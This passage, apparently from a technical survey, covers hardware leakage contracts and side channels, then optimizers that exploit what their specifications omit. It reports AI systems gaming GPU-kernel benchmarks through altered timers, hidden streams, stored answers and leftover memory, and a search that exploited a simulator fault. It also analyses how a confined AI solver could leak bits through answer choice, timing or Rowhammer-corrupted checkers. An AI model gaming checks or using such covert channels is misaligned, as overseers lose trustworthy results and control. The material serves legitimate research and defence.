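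LeaSyn, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a proof. Starting from a few tests of the toy processor, it might first propose a contract that reveals when a load occurs and nothing else, because loads and slow divisions take different times. It then checks short runs and finds that dividing by 0 also takes a different time from dividing by 5, so it adds the divisor to the contract. If the template offers finer atoms, LeaSyn can instead add "is the divisor 0?" and, after another counterexample, "is the divisor 1?". When the check finds no more leaks, LeaSyn calls LeaVe to prove that the contract covers runs of any length.

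The resulting pair of atoms is slightly less exact than A3′, because it distinguishes 0 from 1 although both take 2 cycles. LeaSyn can only find the best contract that its template can express. Wang and colleagues measure this as precision: of the test pairs that a contract marks as distinguishable, the share that the attacker really can distinguish. Their results for six designs were:

| Processor | Total time, in hours | Atoms in the contract | Precision |
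|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, two stages | 44.7 | 8 | 0.998 |
| DarkRISCV, three stages | 23.8 | 8 | 0.999 |
| Sodor, two stages | 3.3 | 8 | 0.998 |
| Ibex, standard small version | 25.0 | 24 | 0.999 |
| Ibex with a simple cache | 24.3 | 27 | 0.579 |
| Ibex with slower multiplication | 28.3 | 24 | 0.999 |

DarkRISCV and Sodor leak only through branches and jumps. All three versions of Ibex also leak whether a divisor is 0, much like the toy processor. The version with slower multiplication also leaks the approximate size of one of the numbers it multiplies.

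The low precision for Ibex with a cache comes from the template. This cache holds a single block, so it reveals only whether the program has used the same address twice in a row. No atom in the template expresses that, so LeaSyn's contract lists the full address of every memory read. The contract is sound, but it rules out some safe programs.

### Testing larger and commercial processors

These proofs cover small processors whose designs are public. Reineke reports that current techniques don't scale to complex commercial cores, and outside researchers couldn't apply them anyway, because manufacturers keep the designs secret. The tool VeloCT does scale to BOOM, an open-source out-of-order processor with ten pipeline stages. But it only sorts instructions into safe and unsafe, and it classes all branches and memory accesses as unsafe, even when they use only public data.

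For designs too large to prove correct against a contract, researchers look for violations instead. A violation is a program and two inputs with the same contract trace but different attacker traces. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (Geier, Hajipour and Reineke, 2025) simulates two copies of a processor side by side with different secrets, and favours test programs that make the copies' hidden states diverge in new ways. It found violations in BOOM. The attacker in its model sees only the total number of cycles, so the method would miss a delay offset by an equal saving later.

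Scam-V applies the same idea to finished Arm chips. It uses a solver to construct a program and two inputs that should be indistinguishable under the leakage model being tested, runs the program on each input, and compares the final contents of the cache. *Validation of Abstract Side-Channel Models for Computer Architectures* (2020) reports that tests on the Cortex-A53, a common processor, refuted every leakage model examined. An extended version of Scam-V found a leak from speculative memory reads. According to *Speculative Leakage in ARM Cortex-A53* (2020), Arm confirmed that the chip was vulnerable.

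Revizor generates random programs and uses them to check Intel processors against contracts for speculation. *Revizor* (2021) reports that the tool found known attacks, including Spectre, and new variants, with no false alarms. Reineke notes that later versions found several unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD chips.

Researchers can now derive contracts from commercial chips too. In *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs*, Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues (2026) use Revizor and Scam-V to find leaks and a solver to write a rule for each one. Their tool, MALCOS, doesn't need a template. It ran 260 million tests on each of four Intel processors, taking about 20 hours per processor. On all four, it found leaks through memory addresses, branches, the counter for repeated string operations, and division by zero. These results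 matched published measurements of which instructions vary in how long they take.

A contract derived this way covers only the leaks that the tests exposed. Tests with MALCOS on the Arm Cortex-A72 and A76 showed that memory reads reveal which cache block they use. On the older Cortex-A53, reads can also reveal a position inside the block. The tests showed no sign of this on the newer chips, but they may have missed the leak, and Moreno Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that finding all leaks may require more tests.

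Manufacturers could settle such questions by publishing contracts themselves. The data-independent timing modes that Arm and Intel offer are a step in this direction, but Reineke considers it an open question how to express them as contracts, because the ISAs still permit timing differences due to speculation. Programmers would also need better tools, since each current tool for checking software assumes a fixed contract.

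### What the attacker function leaves out

A contract covers only the leaks that appear in the attacker function's output, so a processor that satisfies a contract for one attacker function can violate it for another. The toy processor, for instance, takes 33 cycles to divide 100 by 7 or by 8, so it satisfies {A3′} for an attacker who sees when instructions complete. Suppose a new function, ATK′, returns the number of bits that change inside the division unit in each cycle, which an attacker might estimate from the chip's power use. The two divisions will probably give different numbers even though their contract traces are the same. If so, the processor violates {A3′} for ATK′, which the original proof doesn't cover.

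A proof against one attacker also holds against weaker ones. For example, anyone who knows when each instruction completed can calculate the total running time, so a proof against an attacker who sees the completion times also covers one who sees only the total. But if the attacker is assumed to see everything, including the secrets themselves, the processor can satisfy only a contract that lists its entire architectural state as leaked, and no program can use a secret safely under that contract.

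Lau and colleagues write that their proof rules out leaks through "known and unknown timing side channels", because it covers every possible cause of a difference between cycles. They exclude power use and timing differences within a cycle. Their model counts only cycles, so it can't represent Hertzbleed. *Side Channel Secure Software* (Bloem, Hadzic and colleagues, 2026) lists further physical channels, including light emission.

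Tests have the same limit. Scam-V compares cache contents, so it can't detect that a division's duration depends on its operands.

### Extending contracts to power use

Adding power to the attacker function doesn't produce a useful contract, because a chip's power use depends on nearly all the data it handles, and the contract would have to list nearly all of that data as leaked. To protect secrets from power measurements, cryptographers use masking, which splits each secret into random shares. A secret bit x becomes two bits x0 and x1, where x0 is random and x1 is chosen so that x = x0 XOR x1. Each share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever x is, so it reveals nothing about x.

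The security goal changes accordingly. A masked program is t-probing secure if no set e of at most t observations, combined with the public data p, reveals anything about the secrets x. In terms of mutual information:

I(x; p, e) = 0 for every set e of at most t observations

A processor can undermine masking even if the program never combines the shares. Suppose a register holds x0 and the program then writes x1 to it. Changing a bit takes power, so an attacker can measure whether the bit flipped:

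| x0 | x1 | Secret x | Does the register's bit flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The bit flips exactly when the secret is 1, so a single observation of whether it flips reveals the secret. The ISA describes both writes correctly, but a register's previous value has no effect on what the ISA requires next. A power contract can list the old and new values together as one leak. A programmer who reads the contract knows to clear the register between the two writes, so that each change involves only one share.

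In 2022, *Power Contracts* presented a method for proving that such a contract covers all the modelled leaks in a processor's network of logic gates, and applied it to Ibex. The attacker model omitted glitches, which are brief changes in a gate's output while its inputs arrive at different times. In *Closing the Gap*, Haring, Hadžić and Bloem call the earlier contracts "inherently incomplete" for this reason.

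Glitches can leak a secret even when the values at the start and end of the cycle are harmless. Suppose a gate computes x0 XOR x1 XOR r, where x0 and x1 are shares of the secret x, and r is a fresh random bit. The final output is as random as r and reveals nothing about x. But if the output and all the inputs start at 0, and r arrives slightly later than the shares, the output first becomes x0 XOR x1, which is x, and then takes its final value. The output changes 0.5 times on average if x is 0, and 1.5 times if x is 1. An attacker can measure the resulting difference in power over many runs.

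Haring and colleagues added glitches to the model and proved a new contract for Ibex without changing its hardware. They then verified masked programs against the same contract, so their proof extends from the software to the gates.

The extension makes contracts more complicated. Timing contracts can often describe leaks using only the registers, memory and instructions that programmers already know, but a power contract must also describe some of the processor's hidden parts. Proofs must cover individual gates, and Reineke notes that the original method needed a person to define how the processor's states correspond to the contract's. In return, designers verify the hardware only once, and checking each program against the contract can be much faster than checking it against the whole circuit. Programs become larger and slower, because protection against t observations requires at least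 t + 1 shares of every secret. The proof gives no guarantee against an attacker who can combine more than t observations.

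## Cases where optimizers used effects outside their specification

Constant-time code, time protection and masking all tend to make a system slower. Anyone who picks the fastest design that meets a functional specification will tend to leave them out, even without wanting secrets to leak. The same is true of any optimizing solver, a process that searches for the best-scoring solution that meets a specification. Compilers, evolutionary algorithms and AI systems that write programs can all be optimizing solvers.

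### Objectives that omit something

In general terms, the solver's task is:

maximize f(x) over all x in S

S is the set of solutions that meet the specification, and f is the score. For a compiler, S contains every machine-code program that gives the right results, and f is estimated speed. Each solution also has effects that neither the specification nor the score covers, such as how much its running time reveals about a secret. The solver can change these unmodelled dimensions a great deal while it searches for a higher score.

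Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a model in which a person values L attributes of the world but gives an optimizer an objective that mentions only some of them. The model assumes that:

- the person is better off whenever any attribute increases
- all the attributes draw on a shared resource, so raising any one of them uses some of it up
- each attribute i has a lowest possible value, b_i
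- the objective increases with every attribute it mentions and ignores the rest

Their first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state s*, every omitted attribute k ends up at its minimum:

s*_k = b_k

If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, which would free some of the resource without changing the score. It could then use that resource to increase an attribute the objective includes, which would raise the score. So the original state can't have been the best one.

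One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, and the person values their sum. The objective mentions only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with the values in the first row:

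| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The person gains at first, because revenue and engagement started so low. By the end, the objective has risen sevenfold and the person is worse off than at the start.

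The loss is small here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. A second theorem covers losses of any size. Roughly, it requires that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or harmful, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Both theorems assume the objective stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by making the optimizer hold the omitted attributes constant or, under further assumptions, by updating the objective along the way.

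### When the omitted effect goes to an extreme

The first theorem depends on the shared resource. Suppose a solver maximizes speed, s, and ignores secrecy, k, which can be anything from 0 to 5. Let c be the speed that each unit of secrecy costs, so the solver must satisfy:

s + c × k ≤ 10

The outcome depends on c:

| c | Best possible speed | Secrecy at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | Anything from 0 to 5 |
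| −1 | 15 | 5 |

If secrecy makes solutions slower, the solver removes all of it, as the theorem predicts. If secrecy doesn't affect speed, many solutions tie for the best score, and the choice between them depends on accidents such as where the search started. If only one in a thousand of these solutions keeps the secret, the chosen one will usually leak it. If secrecy makes solutions faster, the solver provides as much of it as possible, although nobody specified it.

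In practice, c can change as more secrecy is given up. Giving up a little may save a lot of time, after which giving up more saves no further time.

### Speed optimization as a cause of leaks

Processor designers look for fast hardware that implements an instruction set architecture (ISA), and the ISA doesn't mention leakage. Reineke's toy processor, with its one-cycle shortcut for dividing by 0 or 1, is a simple example. If one division in ten can use the shortcut, the average falls from 32 cycles to:

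0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × 1 = 28.9 cycles

Hiding the divisor completely would add 3.1 cycles to each division, so a search for speed alone would keep the shortcut and the leak. It would not favor a larger leak unless that also saved time. Letting an attacker distinguish a divisor of 7 from one of 8, for example, would save time only if the hardware had a faster method for one of them. Secrecy would therefore fall only as far as reducing it saves time, not to the minimum that the theorem predicts. The theorem assumes that every further reduction in secrecy frees some of the resource.

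Caches and branch predictors save time by handling likely cases faster than unlikely ones, so a program's running time depends on its data or its history. Speculation past a bounds check, which Spectre exploits, is another case.

Compilers make a similar trade when they replace masks with branches, but they maximize estimated rather than actual speed. In Botan, the added branch was slower than the operation it skipped, so a compiler with a better estimate would have kept the masked code, which was faster and protected the secret.

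The history of processors shows that pressure for speed produces leaks. But this history is imperfect evidence about solvers that ignore an effect, because the processor industry knew about the danger and accepted it.

### An AI search for faster caches

An AI system that designs hardware for speed comes closer to the formal problem. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write cache replacement policies, the rules that decide which block a cache discards when it needs room. The models wrote each policy as code for ChampSim, a processor simulator. The main score was the number of instructions the simulated processor completed per cycle. An evolutionary search kept the better policies and prompted the models to improve on them.

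In two days, the search found a policy that beat the best previous one by 5.3 percent on recordings of programs from Google's data centres. On an older and more heavily studied set of programs, it took 18 days to gain 0.9 percent.

The instructions limited each policy to 48 kilobytes of storage and asked for designs that engineers could build, but the scoring that Gupta and colleagues describe has no term for leakage. A replacement policy helps determine what traces a program leaves in the cache, so a new policy could make attacks easier or harder, and the speed score doesn't measure this effect. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) later applied a similar search to prefetchers, and *Agentic Architect* (2026) applied one to both prefetchers and branch predictors, which attackers also exploit.

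One early policy appeared to beat the previous best by 3 to 4 percent because of a fault in the simulator, ChampSim. ChampSim doesn't support policies that let a write skip the last cache before main memory. It has a check against them, but the compiler removes that check in builds optimized for speed. Without the check, a write that skipped the cache disappeared. The policy benefited because it kept more useful data in the cache and sent less traffic to memory. ChampSim replays recorded memory accesses and doesn't check that a computation is correct, so nothing else in it could expose the error.

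The policy exploited an effect that exists only in the simulator, although Gupta and colleagues call this a "simulator escape". On a real machine, losing writes would corrupt data. A search in a simulator can exploit only what the simulator contains, whether by design or by mistake. Candidates can exploit a physical effect that nobody modelled only if they run on physical hardware.

### A circuit that depended on unconnected cells

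Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, tested every candidate circuit on a real field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

The search covered the 1,800 bits that configured a 10-by-10 block of cells. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The circuit had no clock or external timing components. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeated every 1,000,000 and 100,000 nanoseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible.

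Thompson started with 50 random configurations. In each generation, the algorithm copied the best one unchanged and produced 49 more by combining and randomly altering the higher-scoring ones. Each test took about five seconds, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors.

Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values and keeping each change that did not worsen the circuit's performance. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. One cell's output was not connected to anything, though other signals passed through the cell, and fixing that output severely disrupted the circuit.

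Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but didn't establish which. Later experiments linked the cells' influence to delays in nearby signal paths. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* attributes the circuit's ability to measure time to a subtle analogue property, possibly unintended capacitance. The usual digital model of an FPGA omits these effects because it treats every cell as a logic gate that outputs 0 or 1, although a cell is physically a group of transistors with continuously varying voltages.

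The score also did not measure how reliably the circuit worked in other conditions. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the experiment, but made errors when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

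The tests with fixed cells are good evidence that the finished circuit depended on effects outside the digital model, but they don't show that those effects made a better score possible. The search may have found one of many equally good circuits and kept its dependence on neighbouring cells because the score didn't penalize it. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeating the search with the coupling blocked and comparing the scores.

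### Oscillators that amplified a radio signal

Bird and Layzell describe a search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. The search chose how to connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. An oscillator normally gets its timing from a capacitor, but the board had none. A computer measured each real circuit 20 times over 2 milliseconds and calculated its score:

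score = a + k × (fmin / fmax) × (ftarget − |ftarget − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest measured frequency to the highest, fmin / fmax, rewards a steady signal. Circuits at or below 60 Hz scored only a, so that mains hum wouldn't count as oscillation. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so Layzell had to reward output strength, even if the output was only noise, to give the search something to build on.

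Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals whose frequency changed rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The scoring formula did not require a circuit to generate the signal itself.

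The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. They led to an open switch, which provided the very high resistance a circuit needs to pick up such faint signals. The output voltage of many of the non-oscillating circuits rose when someone's hand came near, which is evidence of the high resistance. This fits the radio explanation, but switching off the computers would have been a more direct test, and the paper reports no such test.

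The evidence is better for a case from earlier experiments, in which some circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which confirmed that the circuit had been using the oscilloscope as a connection to ground.

Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They started again when Layzell reloaded the configuration, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the board set its switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuits depended on an initial electric charge that only this order produced.

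### AI-written GPU programs

Since 2025, researchers have reported many cases of AI systems gaming tests of small programs for graphics processors (GPUs). These programs are called kernels, but are unrelated to operating-system kernels. Typically, a language model searches for a kernel that matches a reference program's results within a small tolerance, and the score is how much faster the kernel runs than the reference. KernelBench, the usual benchmark, has 250 such tasks. In nearly all the reported cases, the kernels exploited faults in the software that measured speed or checked results, although they ran on real GPUs and could in principle have exploited physical effects.

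A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that 82 of 250 programs put untimed work on other streams, which produced an apparent 18-fold speedup overall. The fix was to wait for all streams to finish before stopping the timer.

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), reported speedups sometimes exceeded 1,000-fold because a program stored its first result and returned it whenever the test reused the same input. Genuine gains are much smaller. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), Agarwal, Garg and Singhal verified speedups on 22 of 56 problems for the best model they tested, with a median speedup of 1.235 times.

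The checks on results also had faults. When a program releases GPU memory, the old contents stay until something overwrites them. *Kevin* (2025) explains that KernelBench ran the reference program first and then gave the same memory to the candidate. A candidate that calculated only part of the answer could pass because the reference program had left the rest in memory. Sakana AI had a similar problem with its AI CUDA Engineer. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid some correctness checks.

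Among these exploits, using leftover memory is most like a side channel, since the program benefits from data that an earlier program left behind. But the fault is in how the test manages memory, and a tester can fix it without studying the hardware. The test in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) keeps the reference answer's memory reserved until the check finishes.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) counts the exploits in a large set of AI-written submissions. Its checks rejected 589 of them, or 14.5 percent. The four most common exploits were:

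| Exploit | Submissions | How it raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | Calculated with less precise numbers than the task required |
| Altered timer | 134 | Replaced functions that measure running time |
| Hidden streams | 100 | Ran work on streams that the timer didn't cover |
| Stored answers | 67 | Returned a saved result during the timed runs |

The first of these fits the omitted-attribute theorem well. Greater precision takes more time, and a check with a fixed tolerance doesn't reward precision beyond it. A search for speed will therefore tend to reduce precision until the result only just passes. The other three are faults in the test that its designers could describe and fix using concepts they already had.

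These cases therefore provide weaker evidence than the evolved circuits do that a solver will exploit physical effects missing from its specification. They do show how readily a search keeps anything that raises its score. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that their own system's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws.

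The small number of physical exploits may partly reflect good test design. A program could look faster if its data were still in the cache from the previous run, or if the GPU's clock sped up. *SOL-ExecBench* prevents this by clearing the cache before every timed run and locking the clock at 1,500 MHz. Its results therefore can't show how often AI systems would otherwise exploit either effect.

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a borderline case in which a program appeared to run 104 times faster than the reference. The program requested 65,792 bytes of a fast type of memory on an AMD chip that allows only 65,536. The version of AMD's software in use let the program start anyway, and the program returned garbage after 20 microseconds.

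The garbage output passed the check because the task was to produce 16,384 proportions that add up to 1. A typical correct value was about 0.00006, and the check tolerated errors of 0.001, so even an all-zero answer would usually have passed. Agarwal and colleagues found that an all-zero answer passed on 4 of 60 KernelBench problems. The program's speed depended on how the hardware and its software handled an invalid request, but it couldn't have scored well without the loose tolerance. The extra 256 bytes look like an ordinary programming mistake, but a search can select a program for a fault that its author never meant to exploit.

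Wafer's engineers noticed the problem because the program would have needed to perform about 1.7 quadrillion operations per second, more than the chip can manage. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing results with such hardware limits. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, combined this kind of check with fixed rules and an AI judge in live programming competitions. The share of submissions they identified as hacked fell from 3.45 to 0.37 percent. That figure excludes any exploits that all their checks missed. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), two AI judges examined 453 programs that had already passed stricter tests, and the audit confirmed six more hacks.

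## How far a solver could exploit what its specification omits

Thompson's evolved circuit relied on a physical effect that its designer hadn't modelled, whereas AI-written GPU programs have mostly exploited faults in their tests. These cases suggest that an optimizing solver can exploit an unmodelled effect systematically when three conditions hold:

1. The solver, or a solution it tries, can change the effect.
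2. The search receives feedback that depends on the effect, or the solver already knows about it.
3. Using the effect raises the score.

"Systematically" means that a longer search tends to exploit the effect more. The conditions are a way to analyse the known cases, not a theorem, so they need testing against possible counterexamples.

A search can produce a leaky program by accident, for example when many programs tie for the best speed and most of them leak. The score doesn't reward the leak, so a longer search wouldn't make it larger. The conditions therefore predict when a solver will optimize for an effect, but a solver that doesn't meet them can still produce something unsafe.

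When a compiler replaces a mask with a branch, its score indirectly rewards the resulting leak, because the branch raises the estimated speed. Such compilers are therefore not a counterexample either, even though their score doesn't measure secrecy.

Language models are a harder case because a model may use a trick it learned in training on a task that neither rewards the trick nor gives feedback on it. The conditions cover this only if "score" includes whatever the training rewarded, which the model's developers may not know exactly.

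Without feedback or knowledge, a solver can only guess. If an effect depends on getting 20 independent yes-or-no choices right, random guessing succeeds about once in a million tries (2^20 = 1,048,576). If the score rises with each right choice, the solver can settle the choices one at a time, much like an attacker exploiting the early-exit password check.

### Searching in a model and on hardware

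Some solvers search only inside a formal model. For example, a solver might propose proofs to a checker that reports only whether each one is valid. The solver's computation takes time, uses power and leaves traces in caches, so it changes many things that the model omits. But if the hardware works correctly, none of these changes affects the checker's verdict, so the search receives no information about them.

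In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest using a solver like this to automate much of formal verification. Their AI system would interact only with a theorem prover and could only add to a library of formal facts. They expect it to have no significant knowledge of the world beyond mathematics and computer science. However, they also propose training it on all the literature in both fields, which includes explanations of how Spectre and cache attacks work. The system could therefore know a great deal about physical effects even though it would get little feedback from them.

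A time limit would also give the solver some feedback. If the checker discarded every proof that took more than ten minutes, anything that made the solver run faster could improve its score, including effects that the model doesn't describe.

When candidates run on real hardware, physical effects can influence the score in every test. The solver can exploit these effects without understanding them. Thompson's algorithm contained no information about electronics and just kept the configurations that scored well.

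Many engineering projects fall between these extremes. A company might design a chip in a simulator, build it, measure it and use the measurements to improve the next design. The first design gets no feedback from physical effects, but later ones do.

### When an omitted effect changes the results

A leak carries information from the state that a specification describes into something that it omits. Let s be the specified state, such as registers and memory, and u the omitted state, such as the contents of a cache. A correct but leaky machine moves to its next state like this:

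s′ = F(s)

u′ = G(s, u)

The omitted state depends on s, so it can reveal secrets. But the next specified state doesn't depend on u, so a proof about F remains valid however much the machine leaks. (Reading a clock is an exception, because it puts information about u into a register.)

If u can also change s′ in ways that the specification forbids, the machine may produce wrong results. The best-known example is Rowhammer, a weakness of computer memory. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and arranges the cells in rows. Reading one row many times in a short period can make some cells in neighbouring rows lose charge before the memory refreshes them, which may turn a stored 1 into a 0.

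A program can cause this even if it has no permission to access the neighbouring rows. Each of its reads is legal and, according to the ISA, changes nothing in memory. Suppose a neighbouring row holds the operating system's record that the program is allowed to write to page 1,027 of memory, which is 10000000011 in binary. If the last bit flips, the record refers to page 1,026 instead. If that page belongs to the kernel, the program can now alter the kernel's data. In 2015, Google researchers used Rowhammer to give an ordinary program control of a Linux computer.

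Rowhammer undermines correctness as well as secrecy. A flipped bit violates the hardware assumption behind seL4's proof of correct behaviour, so the proof no longer applies to the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware, and cite a 2019 retrospective on Rowhammer by Onur Mutlu and Jeremie Kim.

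Bit flips also weaken the argument that a solver working with a proof checker can't learn about physical effects. If both run on the same machine, a flipped bit in the checker's memory could make it accept an invalid proof. The checker's verdict would then give the solver feedback, and the score would reward the flip. This route is hypothetical, and checking the proof again on a separate machine is an easy defence. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that a checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python.

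### Limits on what an answer can carry

Even if the hardware works perfectly, a solver can send information through its choice of answer. This is a version of Lampson's confinement problem. Suppose a solver has access to a secret, and its task has N valid answers. By choosing among them, the solver can convey at most log2 N bits, however intelligent it is. For 1,000 valid proofs, the limit is:

log2 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits

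The solver may also be able to choose when to answer. If an observer can distinguish T possible reply times, this choice adds at most log2 T bits. A period of 1,000 seconds divided into one-second slots allows up to 9.97 bits. Dividing the same period into millisecond slots only doubles the limit, to 19.93 bits.

The table shows how many answers a solver would need to send a 256-bit key:

| What the solver can choose | Possible messages | Maximum bits per answer | Answers needed |
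|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 1,000 proofs, at any of 1,000 times | 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 13 |
| Any of 1,000 proofs, at a fixed time | 1,000 | 9.97 | 26 |
| One permitted proof or a refusal, at any of 1,000 times | 2,000 | 10.97 | 24 |
| One permitted proof or a refusal, at a fixed time | 2 | 1 | 256 |

The number of valid solutions is hard to count and often enormous. If a proof contains 20 pairs of steps, and each pair can go in either order, the proof has 2^20 valid versions, so the choice of version can carry 20 bits. Different variable names and redundant steps allow many more.

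Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposes a way to remove the solver's choice among correct answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The solver would have to prove that its answer is unique as well as correct. It could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

Most tasks have more than one correct answer, so preventing the solver from choosing among them would require a rule that selects one. The rule could require the shortest proof and, among equally short proofs, the first in alphabetical order. But showing that no shorter proof exists may be far harder than finding a proof. An easier method is to have a trusted program rewrite every proof in a standard form, with fixed variable names and a fixed order of steps. This removes only the differences that the program recognizes. If it reduces 1,000 proofs to eight standard forms,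 the solver can still convey 3 bits by choosing among them. People who need to know only that a theorem is true can discard the proof after checking it.

Ammann would also accept a limit on the entropy of the solver's choice, meaning the average amount of information in that choice. To enforce this limit directly, people would need to know how often the solver picks each answer, which is difficult if they don't trust the solver. Limiting the number of possible answers avoids this problem.

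A canonical answer can still have harmful side effects. If the task is to write a password check and the rule selects the shortest correct program, the result could well be the early-exit routine, which would leak the password even though the solver had no choice of program.

A trusted system can stop a solver from choosing when its answers arrive by holding each one until a fixed deadline, much as seL4's time protection pads each switch between domains. The added delay depends on how much the solver's working time varies. If nine tasks in ten take one minute and the rest take an hour, the average is 6.9 minutes, but a deadline that allows every task to finish makes every user wait an hour. A ten-minute deadline shortens the wait but loses a tenth of the answers. Releasing answers at one, ten or 60 minutes keeps every answer and shortens most waits, but leaks up to log2 3, or about 1.58,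 bits per answer.

Even with a canonical answer and a fixed reply time, the solver can convey one bit per task by choosing whether to answer. That allows up to 1,000 bits over 1,000 tasks, so the number of tasks needs a limit too. A commenter on Ammann's post notes that the energy used for each question could also carry information. Heat, radio signals and the solver's effect on other programs could do the same unless something blocks or masks them. The calculation covers only listed channels, and it doesn't measure harm, which even a single bit can cause by telling an accomplice when to act.

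### What automated searches have found

Whether a solver could use the remaining channels depends partly on how well it can find them. Automated searches for hardware leaks existed before today's AI agents. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes one such tool, Osiris, which generates and tests instruction sequences to discover timing channels.

A newer tool searches finished processors for data that leaks during transient execution between programs or other contexts that should be separate. *TREVEX* (2026) reports tests on 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and Zhaoxin. The tool works without a chip's internal design or a description of what its instructions mean. It found a new leak in the floating-point divider of AMD processors that could let an ordinary program, or even a malicious website, read the operating system's data. Its designers drew on earlier attacks to design the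 search, but they didn't have to specify where the leak was.

Language models can also suggest channels from documentation. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present SCAgent, which looks for information that apps can get from the iPhone's operating system without special permissions. A language model proposes measurements that might reveal what the user is doing. A verifier checks each proposal against the documentation and the app's permissions, and tests whether the measurement distinguishes between activities. The system uses the failures to improve later proposals.

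SCAgent found 39 measurements that earlier studies had not reported. Using these and known ones, it identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1 percent accuracy, and which of 100 websites the user was visiting with 96.7 percent accuracy. Without any of the channels from earlier iPhone studies, its accuracy was still 95.0 percent for apps and 90.1 percent for websites, so blocking only the known channels would have done little to stop it. However, Xu and colleagues had given the system those earlier channels as a starting point and defined what an attacker's app could do. They reported the new channels to Apple in January 2026.

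Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026), in *uGen*, tested whether language models could write working demonstrations of known attacks. This is a different skill from discovering a leak, but their experiment helps to separate the roles of knowledge and feedback. Using the model Qwen3-Coder, they tried four versions of their system on Spectre variant 1, with ten runs each. A run succeeded if it recovered at least half the secret bytes. Some versions could look up notes about the attack, and some had tools for measuring the particular processor:

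| Agents | Notes about the attack | Hardware measurement tools | Successful runs out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | Yes | 0 |
| One | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Two | Yes | No | 1 |
| Two | Yes | Yes | 7 |

With hardware measurements but no notes, the single agent never succeeded. It often attributed its failures to noise or the processor's defences. With notes but no special tools, two agents succeeded only once, although they could still compile and run their programs. These models therefore needed both knowledge and detailed feedback to succeed regularly. Another solver may need only one of these, since Thompson's search had only feedback. The difference between five and seven successes could easily be chance.

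In later tests, the full system reached success rates of up to 100 percent on Spectre variant 1 with Claude Sonnet 4, and 80 percent on a cache attack with Qwen3-Coder. It could produce a working program in under four minutes for $1.25. But the notes came from comparing the models' failures with working attacks that people had annotated. All the models were from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may need less help.

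ProcReverser comes closer to independent investigation. People give it a question about a processor, such as whether the processor predicts dependences between memory accesses. Five agent roles design and review an experiment, write and repair the test program, and interpret the measurements. Before an experiment runs, the system records the result expected under each possible explanation. Lyu and colleagues added this step because the agent analysing the results sometimes settled on an explanation without ruling out others.

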